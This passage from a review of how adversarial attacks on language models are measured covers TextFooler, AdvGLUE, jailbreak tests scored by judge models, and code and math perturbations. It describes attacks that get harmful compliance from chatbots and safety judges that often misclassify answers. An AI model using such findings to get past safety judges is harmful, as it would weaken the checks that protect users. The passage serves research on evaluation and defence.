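The similarity model can be wrong. In an example from Morris, a classifier labels whether a second sentence follows from the statement that two bearded men are sitting side by side. It correctly labels "two men are sitting down" as following. When the second sentence is changed to "two women are standing down", it correctly labels the pair as a contradiction. The similarity model still scores the two versions of the second sentence as close, so a standard test would count the classifier's correct answer as a failure.

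To find out how common such mistakes are, Morris searched for sentences that a similarity model still accepted after at least three words had been replaced with their opposites. These were less than half as common as changes that the similarity model accepted and that fooled a classifier. The Universal Sentence Encoder did better than BERTScore, another similarity model, in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The test assumes that replacing three words with their opposites always changes the meaning, but opposites can partly cancel out, as when "please those who love" becomes "displease those who hate".

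Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose stricter thresholds for TextFooler and added a grammar checker. The table shows the effect on three sets of reviews.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, original thresholds | Meaning rating, stricter thresholds | Attack success, original thresholds | Attack success, stricter thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (films) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
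| Yelp (services) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (films) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

They conclude that the models are fairly robust to this type of attack when changes must preserve meaning and grammar. Readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which used the same three sources, gave the recorded label to 86% of TextFooler's reviews, almost as often as for the unaltered reviews. Many of the changes that the stricter thresholds reject must therefore alter the meaning or grammar without altering the sentiment, so the fall of more than 70 percentage points does not mean that 70% of the original examples had the wrong label. How robust the models appear depends on whether a test requires the same meaning or only the same label.

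The acceptance rule can also change which attack looks better. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack. When both attacks followed the same rules, GeneticAttack's search was slightly more successful, at 95.0% against 91.1% under the loose thresholds and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. TextFooler's apparent advantage came from accepting changes that GeneticAttack would have rejected.

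### How many examples survive human checking?

Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE) is a benchmark of altered sentences for five language tasks, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021, *Adversarial GLUE*) built it from automatic attacks and examples written by people. They report that around 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled human annotators.

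That figure overstates how many examples people rejected. Before anyone read the examples, a program had discarded 60 to 80% of them because they failed to fool other models or had too many changed words. Five trained annotators then labelled each remaining example, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original label. They removed 30 to 40% of the examples that people saw because too few annotators agreed, and 20 to 30% because the majority chose a different label.

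People therefore rejected roughly 50 to 70% of the examples they saw. The label clearly changed in only about 4 to 12% of everything the attacks generated, although the discarded examples may have included more such changes. The automatic filter probably raised the share among the examples people saw, because an altered sentence that seems to fool several models at once is more likely to have a new true label, which the models may all be giving correctly.

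Language models can still fail badly after the doubtful examples are removed and people agree on the labels of the rest. ELECTRA, a leading language model at the time, averaged 93.2% on the ordinary versions of the tasks and 41.7% on AdvGLUE. The second score does not estimate how often a random alteration would succeed, because the benchmark keeps an automatically generated example only if it had already fooled several models.

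### When the answer has no fixed label

A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but a chatbot can answer with any text. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) explains why this makes a successful attack hard to define. In a typical safety test, a researcher sends a harmful request and checks whether the model complies. But people disagree about what is harmful, and many answers fall between a refusal and full compliance. No standard measure of distance between two texts captures how much their meanings differ.

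Developers also differ in what they want their models to refuse. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure, but not all developers train their models to avoid it. If a model reproduces such text whenever a user asks, doing so under attack does not show a loss of robustness. An average over several kinds of harm therefore mixes robustness with differences in what developers intended.

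Early tests searched the model's answer for set phrases. Most later ones use another language model to judge whether the answer is harmful. This partly avoids the question of whether rewording changed the request's true label. If a reworded request no longer asks for anything harmful and the model gives a harmless reply, a good judge will not count the reply as a failure. The test's result therefore depends on how good the judge is.

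### Comparing judge models with people

*A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* compares judge models with human raters. The team took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and collected answers from four open-weight models using five methods, including asking directly. One judge model screened all the answers. The team then labelled 2,370 of the answers it had flagged as harmful, and hired workers labelled another 4,272. The team reviewed 90 of the workers' assignments and agreed with them 95% of the time on whether answers were harmful.

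The raters saw the original request and the model's answer. They scored each answer from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. The raters' scores made 1,437 answers (22%) harmful and 5,205 (78%) harmless. The paper swaps these two percentages, but its remark that higher scores were rarer fits the counts. The screening judge was therefore wrong about most of the answers in this sample.

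The team then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. To compare them across models and attacks, the team selected 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

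A different threshold would not have helped much. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge gave a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. A judge that scored answers at random would do so 50% of the time.

If judges made independent mistakes, agreement among them would be a good sign. The team measured agreement from p, the share of judges that call an answer harmful:

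$$S=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The agreement score S is 1 if all the judges agree and 0 if they split evenly. With four judges, a three-to-one split gives about 0.19. For several requests, the judges were almost unanimous but usually disagreed with the human label. They also tended to fail on the same answers, and a majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of the judges share. When the other three judges were all wrong, the fourth's accuracy fell to as little as 17%.

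These mistakes can change which attack looks most effective. Safety tests usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it produces for a request, so an attack that produces more answers gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless one by mistake. The team corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

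They also recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request. If 22% of flagged answers are harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of five is harmful is about 71%. The real chance may well be lower, because the judge can make the same mistake on several answers to the same request.

### What the comparison leaves out

People labelled only answers that the screening judge had flagged, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to classify. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are plain refusals and the screening judge flags the other 100. A second judge that is right about all 900 refusals and 55 of the flagged answers is 95.5% accurate overall but 55% accurate on the labelled set. So the near-chance results are compatible with the high agreement that earlier studies reported on ordinary test sets. The near-chance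 results still matter for measuring attacks, because flagged answers determine the success rate.

Because of the same selection, nobody labelled any harmful answers the screening judge missed, so the study can't show how often tests overlook successful attacks. The corrected success rates therefore leave out these attacks, although they do remove false alarms.

The raters also judged whether the model complied, so an answer could count as harmful even if its instructions were useless. This is a reasonable standard for testing whether a model refuses, but it can't measure how dangerous an answer is. Some disagreements between a judge model and the raters could arise because the judge model gives more weight to the content.

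All four judges date from 2024, and the study tested only open-weight models. The team expect the same problems in newer models but did not test this.

### Answers that a program can check

A program can check the answers to some language model tasks. It can run code on test inputs, or compare a mathematical result with the known one even if the two are written differently, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Scoring these answers doesn't require a judge model, but the check does not always show whether changing the question also changed the correct answer.

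In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) altered 1,138 Python problems in 34 ways each, producing 38,692 versions. Some changes affected the code supplied with a problem, and others its written description. Each problem has unit tests, which check whether a program gives the right output for chosen inputs.

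If the code is complete, researchers can use the same tests to check the alteration. A working program should still pass after a researcher renames a variable throughout or replaces one kind of loop with an equivalent one. A failure shows that the change affected the program's behavior, though passing does not prove that the two programs are equivalent on every input.

A written description can't be run in this way. If a supposed synonym swap changes "maximum" to "limit", a model may write a sensible program for the new description and fail the original tests. Because the tests keep the label fixed, this would count as a model error even though the question had changed.

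The researchers therefore reviewed a sample of 381 altered problems by hand, although their breakdown adds up to 380. Most of the problems kept their meaning. Some word and character changes made the description less coherent, and the team considered one of the two tools more likely to cause this. In one case, that tool replaced the letter "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same but that a computer treats as a different character. Liu and colleagues don't give the percentage of invalid problems, so readers can't use the review to correct the models' scores.

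*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) provides a more informative check for mathematics. It altered written solutions in ways meant to preserve the final answer and the reasoning. Three graduate researchers independently reviewed 500 altered solutions without knowing which kind of change each contained. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

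| Change to the solution | Final answer preserved | Reasoning preserved | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or redundant steps added | 99.2% | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Steps put in a different order | 94.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Confident wording added | 99.8% | 98.9% | 1.1% |

These rates are much lower than the share of altered sentences that AdvGLUE's annotators rejected, probably because the changes were simpler and followed explicit rules. Checking only the final answer would have missed many of the invalid solutions. Among the reordered solutions, 11.3% were invalid but only 5.9% had a different final answer, so at least 5.4% had the right answer with broken reasoning. A correct final answer is enough if the label describes only the result, but not if it describes the whole solution.

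### Should tests be narrower?

Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers should spend more effort on tests with clear outcomes. A test could cover one easily recognised failure, such as using a slur, instead of combining many kinds of harm. In another, researchers could train a model to withhold a secret key and count an attack as successful only if the key appears in the answer. A simple program can check either result, and two laboratories should get the same score from the same answers. They propose these tests to complement realistic ones, mainly to measure whether attacks and defences are improving.

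They also give arguments against their proposal. Real systems include filters and monitoring as well as a model, so a test of the model alone can miss weaknesses in the rest. Good results on a narrow test can give a false sense of security. Image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes still failed when someone changed the colours or the weather in a scene, and people have found weaknesses in leading language models that automatic attacks missed. Models also change quickly, so a solution to a simplified problem may soon be obsolete.

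When *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only the 41 of its 100 requests that judges handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%. Some of that improvement may be luck, because the study chose the requests using the same judges' results. Even then, nearly one verdict in three was wrong, and the test had lost more than half its requests. The paper warns that safety tests may already favour harms that are easy to judge. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence, and a test limited to easy cases would reveal little about it.
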